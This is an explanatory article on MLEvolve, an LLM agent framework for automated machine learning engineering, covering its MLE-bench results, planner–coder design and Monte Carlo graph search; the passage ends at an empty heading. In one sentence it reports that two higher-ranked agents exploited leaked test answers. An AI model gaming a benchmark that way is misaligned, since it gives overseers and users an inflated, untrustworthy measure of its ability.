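# MLEvolve: Shanghai AI Laboratory's system for autonomous machine learning engineering

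## What is MLEvolve, and what was it built to do?

MLEvolve is an open-source system in which a large language model writes, runs and improves machine learning programs by itself, for up to 12 hours per task. Researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and East China Normal University released the code in February 2026. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe its design and performance in *MLEvolve*, a paper released that June. They tested it mainly on past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a given set of data. They also ran it on 15 mathematical optimisation problems, which suit the same routine of proposing a solution, scoring it and trying again.

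### The work it automates

Machine learning engineering is the work of turning data into a program that makes good predictions. In one Kaggle contest, for example, the task is to identify which of 19 kinds of bird are calling in a sound recording. An engineer would first prepare the data, perhaps by turning each recording into a spectrogram (a picture of pitch against time) and filtering out the low frequencies that contain wind and traffic noise. The engineer would then choose a model, which could be a neural network designed to recognise images, since a spectrogram is an image. Training the model means giving it recordings with known answers and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match.

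A model can do well on its training data by memorising the answers, which is useless for new recordings. So the engineer holds back some of the labelled data during training and scores the model on that part. The engineer can use this validation score to decide what to change. The final result is the finished model's score on a test set whose answers the engineer has never seen.

This work rarely succeeds on the first attempt. Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, describes how engineers usually work on the models that rank search results and recommendations. They form a hypothesis, write it into the code, train a model and evaluate it, often relying on intuition, and then repeat the process. AutoML software already handles parts of the job. Du and colleagues say it has made real progress on separate stages, such as processing data or selecting a model, but often fails to cover the whole process from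 raw data to predictions.

### Agents, frameworks and backbone models

MLEvolve is a framework, often called a scaffold, which is the software that turns a language model into an agent. A language model by itself only produces text. The framework runs it in a loop in which the model writes code, the framework executes the code and returns the output or error message, and the model writes again. The framework also holds the prompts, the tools, any memory of earlier attempts, and the rules for deciding what to attempt next. Users can choose which language model MLEvolve calls, known as the backbone model.

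Agents for machine learning engineering mostly treat the task as a problem of optimising code, according to *stratum* (Phani, Strauss and Schelter, 2026). They generate and run a vast number of candidate programs, guided by scores on held-out data. In MLEvolve, every candidate is a complete program that covers everything from preparing the data to writing out predictions, and the aim is to find the one with the best score before time runs out.

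Du and colleagues call the system "self-evolving", which could mislead, because the backbone model does not change during a run. Instead, the system builds up a collection of programs and a written record of how each one did. The catalogue entry in Scripps AI Enablement's *MLEvolve* classes it as "semi-autonomous" because people define the task, the search space and the means of evaluation. That description seems right, even though nobody intervenes during the 12-hour run.

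### MLE-bench, the main test

Judging how well an agent does this work requires tasks that many people have already attempted, and Kaggle has thousands. In *MLE-bench*, a paper from OpenAI, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 completed Kaggle contests. They dropped community-organised contests, whose quality is less certain, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. After excluding contests whose grading they could not replicate, they kept 75 for the benchmark and set aside another seven for people still developing an agent.

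They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution to each contest, excluding model training time. They rated 22 contests as low complexity (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours). The 22 low-complexity contests also form a smaller test, MLE-bench Lite, which takes fewer resources to run.

Kaggle often keeps a contest's test set secret even after the contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth, and left the rest for the agent to train on. They checked that the new test set resembled the original by comparing how the contest's example submission scored on both. Because the agent and the humans faced slightly different test data in many contests, a medal on MLE-bench is an estimate of where the agent would have placed.

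The agent submits a file of predictions, which grading code scores. The benchmark then places the score on the contest's human leaderboard, as if the agent had competed at the time. Kaggle contests can have a public leaderboard, which contestants see while they work, and a private one. Chan and colleagues used the private one because some submissions are fitted too closely to the public one. The rank needed for a medal depends on the number of teams. In a contest with 2,000 teams, a team must finish in the top 200 for bronze, the top 100 for silver and the top 14 for gold. With 80 teams, 32nd place is enough for bronze.

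The main measure is the medal rate, the share of contests in which the agent's submission would have won at least bronze. Developers normally run the whole benchmark three times and report the average, because agents' results vary considerably between runs. A perfect score would be exceptional by human standards. Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests, and those nine could choose which contests to enter.

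Some rules are meant to prevent cheating. The predictions must come from a model separate from the agent, so the language model may not fill in answers from memory. The agent may not look at solutions online. Chan and colleagues also disqualify code that too closely resembles public notebooks from the same contest. While working, the agent can use a tool to check whether its file is valid, but the tool gives no score.

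The default time limit is 24 hours per contest, on a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. Developers may depart from these defaults but are asked to report any changes, according to the *MLE-bench* code repository, which also hosts the public leaderboard.

### Earlier agents

OpenAI's first results show how much an agent's performance depends on both its framework and its backbone model. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three frameworks. It won medals in 8.7% of Kaggle contests with AIDE, which was designed for them, but in 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are general-purpose. The general-purpose agents did worse partly because they tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until 24 hours had passed or it had produced 500 candidates. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model,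 AIDE's medal rate rose to 16.9%. Comparisons between agents that differ in both framework and backbone are therefore hard to interpret, and this problem affects almost every number about MLEvolve.

AIDE arranges its candidate programs as a tree, in which each new program is a revision of an earlier one. Its search is greedy, which means roughly that it takes the best program so far and tries to improve it. A greedy search can get stuck at a local optimum, a program that no small change improves even though a quite different program would perform better. For example, an agent might spend hours tuning one kind of neural network when another kind would have worked better.

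ML-Master, which joined the leaderboard in June 2025, used Monte Carlo tree search instead. This method runs more trials in the parts of the tree that have given good results, but still occasionally returns to less-explored parts. With DeepSeek-R1 as its backbone, ML-Master reached 29.3% in 12 hours.

MLEvolve's direct predecessor is AutoMLGen, from the same two institutions. Six of the nine people who wrote *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also co-wrote the MLEvolve paper. AutoMLGen kept the tree search but let a new program draw on programs elsewhere in the tree, which turns the tree into a graph. It also gave the language model a hand-made knowledge base on models, data preparation and competition tricks. It won medals in 36.4% of the contests with a 12-hour time limit. The same result very probably appears on the public leaderboard as InternAgent, the project whose repository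 holds AutoMLGen's code, because that entry has the same score and time limit. The InternAgent entry and ML-Master both used DeepSeek-R1, so the entry's seven-point lead is one of the cleaner comparisons available.

### What its makers wanted to fix

Du and colleagues built MLEvolve around three complaints about existing agents. One is that the branches of the search, each a line of programs descended from the same first draft, cannot share what they find. If one branch finds a better way to handle rare bird species, an ordinary tree search cannot pass it to the others. As part of the same complaint, the researchers say that most agents explore in the same way from start to finish, even when little time remains.

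They also object that agents do not reuse experience. After each attempt, a typical search passes back only a score, without the reasons for the success or failure, so the agent may repeat a mistake it made hours earlier.

The last complaint is that many agents mix planning with coding. They have the language model decide what to change and write the new program in a single step, often rewriting all the code. This is slow and can alter parts that already worked.

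The criticism about isolated branches holds for plain tree search, but AutoMLGen had already addressed it eight months earlier, so MLEvolve at most extends that remedy. "Memoryless" is too strong a description of the field. The AutoMLGen paper credits ML-Master with a memory mechanism, and the MLEvolve paper concedes that several recent agents have one, but objects that these mechanisms need extra calls to a language model or offer only fixed knowledge. The group openly cites its own AutoMLGen, along with ML-Master, as an example of an agent that rewrites whole programs.

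MLEvolve has a component to address each complaint: a graph search that narrows over time, a memory that the system consults before choosing a plan, and a planner separate from the coder, which can edit a few lines without rewriting the rest. The first release included all three, at least in outline.

### From the February release to the October revision

That release came on 14 February 2026, along with a leaderboard entry of 61.33% in 12 hours, using Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview as the backbone. The project page, InternScience's *MLEvolve*, announced first place on MLE-bench. Two agents scored higher, but their developers had acknowledged that the agents exploited leaked test answers. Among the other entries, MLEvolve tied for first with PiEvolve, which took 24 hours to reach 61.33% and had scored 52% at 12 hours.

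The February material covers only Kaggle-style contests, except for a mention that MLEvolve also writes the code inside InternAgent 1.5, a larger system for automated research. In March the developers added support for backbones from other companies. At the start of June they announced a higher medal rate, 65.3%, along with results on mathematical problems, and the paper appeared a few days later. By then they had switched to a newer backbone, Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview. Both changes to the framework and the better language model may have contributed to the four-point gain since February, but their effects can't be separated using the two medal rates alone.

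MLEvolve's results in mathematics drew the attention. *MLEvolve Beats AlphaEvolve at Its Own Game*, an item on the small news site Clauday, led with the comparison to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's well-known agent for discovering algorithms. It reported that the paper was at the top of the list on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with more than 300 upvotes. The headline slightly overstates the result, since AlphaEvolve still has the better result on at least one of the problems. The group posted a revised version of the paper on 23 October, with the same 65.3% medal rate as in June.

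### The two headline claims

In the revised paper, Du and colleagues report that MLEvolve earned medals in 65.3% of the 75 MLE-bench contests, averaged over three runs. They claim this is the best result of any existing method, and that it took half the usual time. On the 15 mathematical problems taken from the AlphaEvolve paper, they report that MLEvolve had the best result on 11, compared with AlphaEvolve, a later version of it and three other specialised systems.

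The researchers ran MLEvolve themselves but took the rival agents' MLE-bench scores from the public leaderboard or the rivals' papers. Those agents used different backbone models, most of them older. MLEvolve also ran on an Nvidia H200, which is far more powerful than the benchmark's default A10, so running for half the time does not mean it used half the computation.

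## How does MLEvolve write and revise a machine learning program?

MLEvolve works through a contest in a series of attempts, most of which revise an earlier program.

### The first draft

An agent on MLE-bench starts with a folder of data and a text file describing the contest, which Chan and colleagues copied from Kaggle. Under the benchmark's instructions, the agent must train a model, run it on the test data and save the predictions in a file called submission.csv. The attempt fails if the file is missing or in the wrong place.

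MLEvolve's Draft Agent then writes a first program, which covers preprocessing, feature engineering (turning raw data into quantities a model can learn from), model training and prediction. Du and colleagues write the aim of the search as

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} h(T, s)$$

where T is the task, S is the set of possible programs and h(T, s) is the score of program s on that task. The best program, s*, is the one with the highest score, or the lowest if the score measures error. In practice h is normally a validation score.

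In the AutoMLGen paper, Du and colleagues show a first draft of a program for a contest on detecting right whale calls. The program converts each recording to a standard sampling rate, uses MuQ, a network pretrained on music, to turn it into a list of numbers, and trains a simple classifier on those lists. Some test recordings are longer than the two-second training clips, so the program cuts them into two-second windows and keeps the highest probability from any window. MuQ is an odd choice for whale calls, but according to the accompanying plan, its features may transfer. A draft in MLEvolve has the same scope, from preparing the data to making predictions.

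### Planner and coder

Once a working program exists, MLEvolve usually splits each revision between two roles, a planner and a coder. The planner decides which modules to change, such as the model's design or the training procedure, and why. It uses the output of earlier runs, the history of the branch and records of similar attempts. The coder decides how to make the change, and should leave working parts of the program alone.

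The planner outputs a structured note that names the modules to change, describes the change and gives a reason for it. The note can also list what to keep. In one revision of a bird-call program, it listed the random seed, the data split and the main architecture.

In Du and colleagues' examples, the planner's notes include function names, numerical settings and even whole lines of code, so the coder mostly has to fit them into the file. This makes the division between "what" and "how" less clear than they describe. The split still seems useful, because the planner chooses a change before the coder writes any code and leaves a record that a person can read afterwards.

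The coder has three ways of working:

- **Base mode** writes a whole program from scratch. MLEvolve uses it when it has no reliable program yet, especially for first drafts.
- **Stepwise mode** writes one module at a time, following the planner's specification. It is for complex tasks with several stages of processing, where a whole program would be hard to write in one go.
- **Diff mode** edits a program that already works. The coder quotes the old lines and supplies new ones to put in their place.

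Du and colleagues describe on the project page how a run can chain the three modes to move from a broad strategy to precise fixes.

MLEvolve's diff mode edits parts of a program, whereas some agents rewrite all of it. This saves some time, but training a neural network often takes far longer than writing its code, so the control over each change seems more important. Suppose a revision alters only the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If the score then improves, the loss function is probably the reason, although scores also vary a little by chance. After a full rewrite, any of the changes could be responsible. When the researchers replaced this whole method of writing and revising code with one-shot generation, results got worse.

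### Checking, running and repairing the code

Before a program runs, the Code Review Agent looks for naming and import errors, suspicious patterns, and any mismatch between the score the program computes and the one the contest uses. The Data Leakage Agent checks whether information from the held-back data was used in training, which would inflate the validation score. For example, a program might rescale all its recordings by the average loudness of the full set, including the held-back ones. Google Research's *MLE-STAR*, a rival agent, also has a leakage checker, and its developers attribute part of the agent's performance to it.

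The framework then executes the program. The Result Parse Agent reads the log and extracts the score, whether the run succeeded, and anything else worth passing on to later attempts. If the program crashed, the Debug Agent receives the error message and makes a small repair. It repeats this until the program runs or it reaches a retry limit.

Even a small repair can require several linked changes. In one AutoMLGen example, from a contest on finding salt deposits in seismic images, the program crashed because its loss function was unsafe in the lower-precision arithmetic it used to save time. The language model substituted a safe version, but this took the network's raw outputs, so the language model also removed the network's last step, which converted outputs into probabilities. It then had to restore that conversion in the parts of the program that computed the validation score and made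 predictions.

Repairs sometimes include changes unrelated to the bug. In another example from Du and colleagues, the error was in a function that encodes predictions for the submission file. The language model fixed it, but in the same step it tripled the number of image channels going into the network and lengthened the training. Those extra changes may well have helped, but they made it hard to tell what caused the next score. AutoMLGen used an older backbone model, DeepSeek-R1, so MLEvolve may make such changes less often.

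MLEvolve has nine agents, including the five above. Of the other four, the Improve Agent makes the ordinary revisions, usually in Diff mode with guidance from the planner. The Evolution, Fusion and Aggregation agents run when progress stalls, and each uses a different set of earlier programs.

Du and colleagues call these agents a "team", though all nine use the same backbone model and differ only in the instructions and information that the framework gives them. A reviewing agent may therefore overlook the same errors as the coder, and the paper doesn't report how many errors the reviewing agents catch or miss. MLEvolve does at least have a separate agent for leakage, which AutoMLGen covered in a single review step along with everything else.

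### A worked case: grading eye disease

The fullest example of a revision comes from aptos2019-blindness-detection, one of the low-complexity contests. The task is to grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages blood vessels in the retina and can cause blindness. According to *40th place solution aptos2019 blindness detection*, a write-up by a silver medallist, Aravind Eye Hospital in India supplied the photographs and a clinician graded the severity of each from 0 to 4. MLE-bench gives the agent about 3,300 of the 3,662 images in Kaggle's training set.

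The contest's measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares predicted grades with the clinician's. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The penalty is proportional to the square of the error, so predicting grade 0 for a grade 4 eye carries 16 times the penalty of being off by one grade.

The branch began with a program that corrected the photographs' colours, cropped their uninformative borders and trained a model for ten passes through the data. The model used DINOv3, a large vision transformer from Meta that had already learned general visual features from a huge collection of images. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and computes how they relate to one another. The program's loss function penalised a predicted grade more heavily the further it was from the correct one, which suits the contest's measure. The draft's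 description mentions joining three steps into one script, so the coder probably used Stepwise mode.

After six steps, counting the draft, the score had stopped improving. The branch had tried three remedies, which the planner's note groups together as regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training data. One remedy was to keep a running average of the model's internal numbers during training. Another, Mixup, blends pairs of training images along with their labels. The last was cross-validation, which trains several copies of a model and holds back a different part of the data from each. (Cross-validation is mainly a way to measure models, or to average them, so the label is loose.)

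The Evolution Agent then reviewed the branch's history, and the planner attributed the problem to the architecture. It noted that patches of 16 by 16 pixels can dilute microscopic damage to the retina, including microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The planner proposed adding a ResNet50, a convolutional neural network with 50 layers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it can detect a small pattern wherever it occurs.

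In the new design, both networks look at the same photograph. Each produces 2,048 numbers, the program joins the two lists into one of 4,096, and the final layers use the joined list to predict the grade. The coder made the change through a few small edits:

1. Import the software library that supplies the ResNet50.
2. Create the ResNet50 inside the existing model.
3. Widen the final layers to accept 4,096 numbers.
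4. Pass each image through both networks and join the results.
5. Add the ResNet50 to the list of parts that training adjusts.

These edits depend on one another. The program would crash without the third, and without the fifth it would run but never adapt the ResNet50 to retinas, which is harder to notice. The plan also required the coder to keep the model's name and the form of its inputs and outputs, so that the rest of the program could use the new model unchanged. The class is therefore still named after DINOv3, though it now contains a ResNet as well.

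The planner's explanation about small lesions is a hypothesis that the language model wrote before the experiment, and nobody tested it separately. Du and colleagues give no score from before or after the change, so the example shows how a revision works but not whether this one helped. Even a better score would not have confirmed the explanation, because combining two different networks often improves predictions whatever the original weakness was. To test it, someone would have to compare the ResNet50 with, say, a second transformer of similar size, or check whether the gains came from eyes with tiny lesions.

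The hypothesis is plausible. *40th place solution aptos2019 blindness detection* describes combining five convolutional networks, though they were EfficientNets, which the medallist had found to work better than most alternatives, including several ResNets. The contest took place before vision transformers became common, so it can't show whether they or convolutional networks are better for this task.

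### What "end to end" covers

Du and colleagues describe MLEvolve's work as "end-to-end" machine learning engineering, meaning that it runs from data preparation to model training and inference (using the trained model to make predictions). The phrase is fair as a contrast with AutoML tools that handle a single stage, but this use of it is narrow. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) adopts a five-stage model of data science, from defining the problem and collecting data to deploying and maintaining the result. On MLE-bench, MLEvolve covers roughly the middle of that process.

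Before any agent started on the eye contest, the hospital had taken the photographs, the clinician had graded them, and the contest's organisers had decided what to predict and how to score it. MLEvolve takes the scoring measure, quadratic weighted kappa, as given, but choosing a measure is a medical judgement as well as a technical one. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises a missed severe case exactly as much as a healthy eye wrongly graded severe, whereas the missed case might matter much more to a screening programme. *Deep Learning Approach to Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, which describes the method that placed 54th out of 2,943 in the contest, also reports sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes it correctly identifies as healthy) when presenting the method as a screening tool.

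The benchmark grades a file of predictions, which is no use to a clinic. Someone would still have to turn the program into a working service, test it on new patients and cameras, explain its errors to doctors and watch for any decline in accuracy.

Most systems of this kind have the same gaps. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 agents across six stages of data science work and found that most concentrate on exploring data and building models, and neglect the business problem, deployment and monitoring. It also found that more than 90% lack explicit mechanisms for trust and safety, such as protection against bias or leaks of private data. MLEvolve's reviewing agents look for bugs and inflated scores, not for these risks.

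MLE-bench can't test the missing early stages, because people had already completed them in the contests it uses. It includes only contests with descriptions clear enough to work from. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research often lacks a clear problem statement, and that working out the right data and measure is part of the job. MLEvolve's search needs a score after every attempt, so anyone who uses it on a new problem must first decide what that score should be.

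## How does MLEvolve decide what to try next?

After each attempt, MLEvolve chooses which program to revise next and which other programs to show the language model while it writes the revision. It makes both choices using Progressive Monte Carlo graph search (Progressive MCGS), which extends Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method introduced in 2006 for computers to play the board game Go.

### Monte Carlo tree search

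MCTS balances exploitation, which means choosing whatever has the best record so far, with exploration, which means testing the alternatives. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains the dilemma with a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays $10 with a probability of 0.1, and the other pays $1,000 with a probability of 0.002. After 50 tries, a gambler has probably won something from the $10 arm and nothing from the $1,000 arm, and may decide to stay with the $10 arm. The $1,000 arm pays twice as much on average, but the gambler can only discover this by pulling it many more times, even though it seems worthless.

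In a tree search, every fork in the tree is a slot machine of this kind, and the options at the fork are its arms. MCTS repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Select.** Start at the root of the tree and move down, using a formula to pick a child at each fork, until you reach a node to extend.
2. **Expand.** Add a new child to that node.
3. **Run.** Find out how good the new child is. A Go program does this by playing random moves to the end of the game and noting who won.
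4. **Update.** Move back up to the root, adding the result to the record of every node on the way.

In MLEvolve, each node is a complete machine learning program, except for the root, which is an empty starting point. The root's children are the first drafts. To expand a node, MLEvolve has the language model write a new program from it. It then runs that program and reads its validation score.

A computer can play out a random game of Go almost instantly, but training a neural network may take an hour. MLEvolve allows at most 500 attempts per contest and works on three at a time, so a 12-hour search would get through about 36 if each took an hour. In one set of MCTS experiments that Plaat describes, on simplifying very long algebraic expressions, each search made between 300 and 10,000 expansions. MLEvolve therefore often has to choose what to try next based on very little evidence.

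Working on three attempts at once also means that each search lacks some of the statistics the others are still collecting. MLEvolve may therefore choose a program to revise just before a result arrives that would have changed the choice.

### The selection formula

At each fork, Du and colleagues have MLEvolve pick the child i with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(i) = Q_i + c(t)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_i+\varepsilon}}$$

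Here Q<sub>i</sub> is the average reward of the attempts at that child or below it, N<sub>i</sub> is the number of those attempts (its "visits"), and N<sub>parent</sub> is the number of visits to the parent. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The factor c(t) sets the weight of exploration and falls over time.

The first term favours children with a good record, and the second favours children that have had few visits. Each time the search visits one child, N<sub>parent</sub> rises and its siblings' bonuses grow slightly. The logarithm gradually slows this growth but never stops it, so the search would eventually revisit every child if it ran for long enough.

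The reward for an attempt has three possible values:

- **−1** if the program fails or produces no valid score;
- **1** if it runs but does not beat the best score in its branch;
- **2** if it sets a new best score for its branch.

Suppose a program has nine visits: its own first run, five attempts descending from revision A and three descending from revision B. Three of the A attempts set a new best for the branch and the other two ran without setting one, so A's average reward is 8/5, or 1.6. One of the B attempts set a new best and the other two ran without setting one, so B's average is 4/3, or about 1.33.

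| Child | Visits | Average reward | UCT value at c = √2 | UCT value at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.60 | 2.56 | 1.94 |
| B | 3 | 1.33 | 2.57 | 1.77 |

At the start of a search, when c is √2 (about 1.41), B narrowly wins despite its worse record because it has been tried less often. Late in the search, when c is 0.5, A wins easily.

Early on, when there have been few visits, a single result can redirect the search. Suppose the search goes to B. If the new program sets another branch best, B's average rises to 6/4, or 1.5, and the search picks B again because its value is 2.59 against A's 2.58. If the program runs without setting a best, B's value drops to 2.34, and if it crashes, to 1.84. In either case, the search turns to A.

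Whether MLEvolve's starting value of √2 means a lot of exploration depends on how much the average rewards can differ. Plaat advises a low constant when computing power is scarce. In the experiments on algebraic expressions, about 0.4 worked best for searches of 300 expansions, and values between 0.7 and 1.2 worked best for searches of 3,000. Plaat's formula uses a win rate between 0 and 1, whereas MLEvolve's average reward can be anywhere from −1 to 2. On a scale three times as wide, √2 is equivalent to about 0.47, which is close to what those experiments would suggest. If all the programs run, however, the averages can differ by at most 1, and √2 then means a lot of exploration.

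In games, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) is mathematically guaranteed to settle on the true value of a position, given enough playouts. This guarantee offers little reassurance about MLEvolve, because MLEvolve makes a few hundred attempts at most and its rewards change during the search. A program that would earn 2 early in a branch might earn only 1 later.

### What the rewards leave out

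A tiny improvement earns the same reward as a large one. If a branch's best score rises from 0.9000, the reward is 2 whether the new score is 0.9001 or 0.95. Validation scores vary slightly by chance, so some of these rewards must go to programs that are no better than the ones they replaced.

Such a crude scale is practical because the 75 contests in MLE-bench use many different measures, and a gain of 0.01 may be trivial on one and decisive on another. Three fixed values work for all of them without rescaling, and Du and colleagues kept the same settings for every contest. They argue that separating failures, working programs and real improvements gives the search a stable signal.

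The rewards measure progress within a branch, not how good the branch is. If one branch is stuck at 0.95 while another creeps from 0.70 to 0.71 to 0.72, every working revision in the strong branch earns 1 and each small improvement in the weak one earns 2, so the formula steers the search towards the weak branch. That may be sensible early on, when a poor but improving branch could still overtake the others, but with an hour left it would usually waste time.

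AutoMLGen, MLEvolve's predecessor, compared each program with its parent, so a revision could earn a reward for recovering from a bad step even if the branch had done better before. It also gave a bonus for fixing a bug. MLEvolve is stricter because it compares each program with the best one in its branch. A repaired program that falls short of that one gets only the ordinary reward of 1.

### How the search narrows

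The "progressive" part of the name refers to two changes that take place during the 12 hours. AutoMLGen had neither.

One is the decline of c(t) from √2 to 0.5. The decline presumably begins at 30% of the time budget and ends at 70%, the two points given in the settings. Plaat describes an earlier MCTS scheme for simplifying large formulas in which the constant falls towards zero, so that the search starts broadly and goes deeper towards the end. MLEvolve's constant stops at 0.5, so its selection formula keeps some exploration throughout.

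The other is a gradual switch to a different selection rule. Instead of moving down the tree from the root, this rule takes the three programs with the best scores anywhere in the search and picks one at random, with odds weighted by rank:

$$P(v_i) = \frac{1/\text{rank}(v_i)}{1/1+1/2+1/3}$$

The best program has a 6/11 chance (about 55%) of being chosen, the next 3/11 (27%) and the third 2/11 (18%). Du and colleagues call this elite-guided exploitation. It compensates for the reward scheme, which ignores programs' actual scores, by ranking programs on those scores. A branch improving slowly from 0.70 won't be chosen under this rule while others are at 0.95.

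For the first half of the time budget, the UCT formula makes every choice. Its share then falls, reaching 20% when 70% of the time has gone, and stays there. In a 12-hour run, the schedule looks like this:

| Time elapsed | Exploration constant c | Choices made by UCT | Choices made by the elite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.6 hours | √2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3.6 to 6 hours | falling | 100% | 0% |
| 6 to 8.4 hours | falling to 0.5 | falling to 20% | rising to 80% |
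| 8.4 to 12 hours | 0.5 | 20% | 80% |

The elite rule doesn't require the top three programs to come from different branches. If one branch has made a series of small improvements, its last three versions may fill all three places, and MLEvolve would then spend most of the final hours on variations of one program.

Du and colleagues describe the schedule as "entropy-inspired". Entropy here measures how widely the search spreads its attempts over the branches:

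$$H(\pi_t) = -\sum_i \pi_t(i)\log \pi_t(i)$$

where π<sub>t</sub>(i) is branch i's share of recent choices. Raising e to the power of H converts it into an effective number of branches. Four branches with equal shares give exactly 4. If one of them takes 70% and the others 10% each, the effective number is about 2.6.

But the schedule depends only on elapsed time, not on this measurement. The researchers calculated the entropy separately to check that the search had narrowed, and it had. So the switch begins after six hours even if no branch has produced anything good, and it can't begin earlier even if one branch is clearly ahead after two hours. On the project page, Du and colleagues call the switching "budget-aware", which is more accurate.

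The narrowing also affects which programs MLEvolve works on more than what kind of work it does on them. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) labelled the techniques that MLEvolve and two other agents used during their runs. The other two moved late in their runs towards steps that boost performance, such as combining several models, while MLEvolve's mix of techniques hardly changed after the first tenth of the run.

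### Four kinds of expansion

Once MLEvolve has selected a program, it has to decide what else the language model should see. Du and colleagues write every expansion in the same form:

$$v_{\text{new}} = g_o(v_t, R)$$

where v<sub>t</sub> is the selected program, g<sub>o</sub> is the operation (such as improving or debugging it) and R is a set of other programs for reference. The four kinds of expansion differ mainly in R.

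| Kind of expansion | Reference programs | When it happens | Parent of the new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary expansion | None | By default | The selected program, or the root for a first draft |
| Intra-branch evolution | Its most recent ancestors in the branch | After three attempts in a row without a new branch best | The selected program |
| Cross-branch reference | The best programs from other branches | When a branch stagnates later in the search and other branches have strong programs | The selected program |
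| Multi-branch aggregation | The best programs from several branches | After six attempts without a new overall best | The root |

Primary expansion covers routine drafting, improving and debugging. MLEvolve starts with three drafts and can add two more this way, for a maximum of five branches.

When a branch stagnates, MLEvolve first tries intra-branch evolution, which gives the language model recent attempts from that branch, including the failures, and asks it to work out which changes helped. The eye-disease program gained its second neural network this way. MLEvolve uses cross-branch reference later, which makes sense because the other branches need time to produce something worth borrowing.

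When the search as a whole is not making progress, MLEvolve uses multi-branch aggregation. This starts a new branch at the root with a program that combines ideas from several existing branches, which are left unchanged. Aggregation can add at most two branches, bringing the maximum to seven.

Six attempts is a low threshold for a search that runs three at a time, because it equals two rounds of work. Improvements become rarer as scores rise, so without the limit of two new branches, the system might keep starting more for the rest of the run. But with the limit, two early stretches without improvement could use up both new branches before the others have produced much to draw on.

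AutoMLGen already had all four kinds of expansion, but Du and colleagues described what triggered them more loosely. For example, a new combined branch appeared when the existing branches had accumulated "sufficient trajectories".

### Why borrowed ideas earn no credit

MLEvolve records two kinds of link between programs. A primary edge joins a program to its parent, and a reference edge joins it to any other program that the language model was given while writing it. Reference edges turn the tree into a graph, but selection and rewards use only the primary edges. If a program in branch 2 uses an idea from branch 5 and sets a new best result, the reward goes only to its ancestors in branch 2.

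Du and colleagues pass the reward to a program's ancestors but not to its reference programs, because they say a reference edge records reuse of information, not descent. This also keeps the arithmetic simple, since each program has one parent, and so one path back to the root, and each ancestor receives the reward once. The language model may also use little of a reference program, so rewarding every program on the list would often credit programs that contributed little.

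The drawback is that the search can't identify which programs are good sources of ideas. A program might supply the key component of three successful revisions elsewhere and still get a low UCT value. It will keep serving as a reference only if its own score is high enough.

The graph is therefore a modest addition to an ordinary tree search, since removing the reference edges leaves a standard tree. It also differs from what specialists would expect from the name. Earlier work on Monte Carlo graph search, mostly on planning and reinforcement learning, merged identical states reached by different routes so that the search wouldn't examine them twice, but MLEvolve never merges programs.

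MLEvolve's memory of earlier attempts can also bring in a lesson from another branch during any planned revision, including one with no reference programs. Reference edges therefore do not capture everything that passes between branches.

### Two examples from the bird-call contest

Both of the paper's examples of borrowing between branches come from mlsp-2013-birds, a contest to identify 19 bird species in sound recordings. A recording may contain several species or none, so the model makes 19 separate yes-or-no predictions, and the correct answer is usually no.

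In the example of cross-branch reference, the stagnating branch trained its model with focal loss, which reduces the penalty for predictions that are nearly right so that training concentrates on the hard ones. Focal loss multiplies the penalty by 0.1², or 0.01, whether the model gives an absent species a 10% chance of being present or a present species a 90% chance. The planner argued that this equal treatment was the problem because the many easy "no" answers, though each counts for little, could together outweigh the few bird calls.

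A strong program in another branch used asymmetric loss, which treats present and absent species differently. With the planner's settings, the multiplier becomes 0.1 for the present species and 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, for the absent one, so a correctly detected call counts a thousand times as much as an equally easy "no". Another setting is meant to remove the penalty entirely when the model gives an absent species less than about a 5% chance.

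The coder made the change in two edits. It replaced the definition of the loss function, then changed the line in the training code that used it. In its note, the planner named the program it had borrowed the idea from.

The planner's reasoning is plausible, but its evidence is thin. The strong program uses asymmetric loss, but it also differs from the stagnating one in other ways, so the loss may not be what makes it strong. The note also contains no examples to support its claim that asymmetric loss "consistently" does better in tasks of this type. Du and colleagues do not report the scores before and after the change.

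In the example of multi-branch aggregation, the whole search had stagnated, and the language model wrote a new program from parts of five branches:

- From branches 3 and 5 it took EfficientNet-B1, an image-recognition network, along with a special way of summarising the network's output. Taking the average over a whole recording can bury a short call, while taking the maximum discards the background. The borrowed method, generalised mean pooling, learns a compromise between them during training.
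- Branch 6 supplied a filter that keeps only frequencies between 500 and 8,000 hertz, to cut out background noise.
- Focal loss came from branch 6 as well.
- Branches 1 and 4 contributed five-fold cross-validation and a safeguard against missing or extreme values in the data. The program averages the predictions of the five resulting networks.

The resulting program is sensible, but it does less than the plan describes. It loads the recordings at 16,000 samples a second, so they contain no frequencies above 8,000 hertz. The filter's upper limit therefore has no effect, and only the lower limit removes noise.

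The new branch also adopted focal loss, which the planner in the other example had blamed for a lack of progress. The two examples may come from different runs or different stages of one run, but they show that the language model will give a confident explanation for whichever component the reference programs contain. MLEvolve ultimately chooses between focal and asymmetric loss by validation score.

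### What the search rules guarantee

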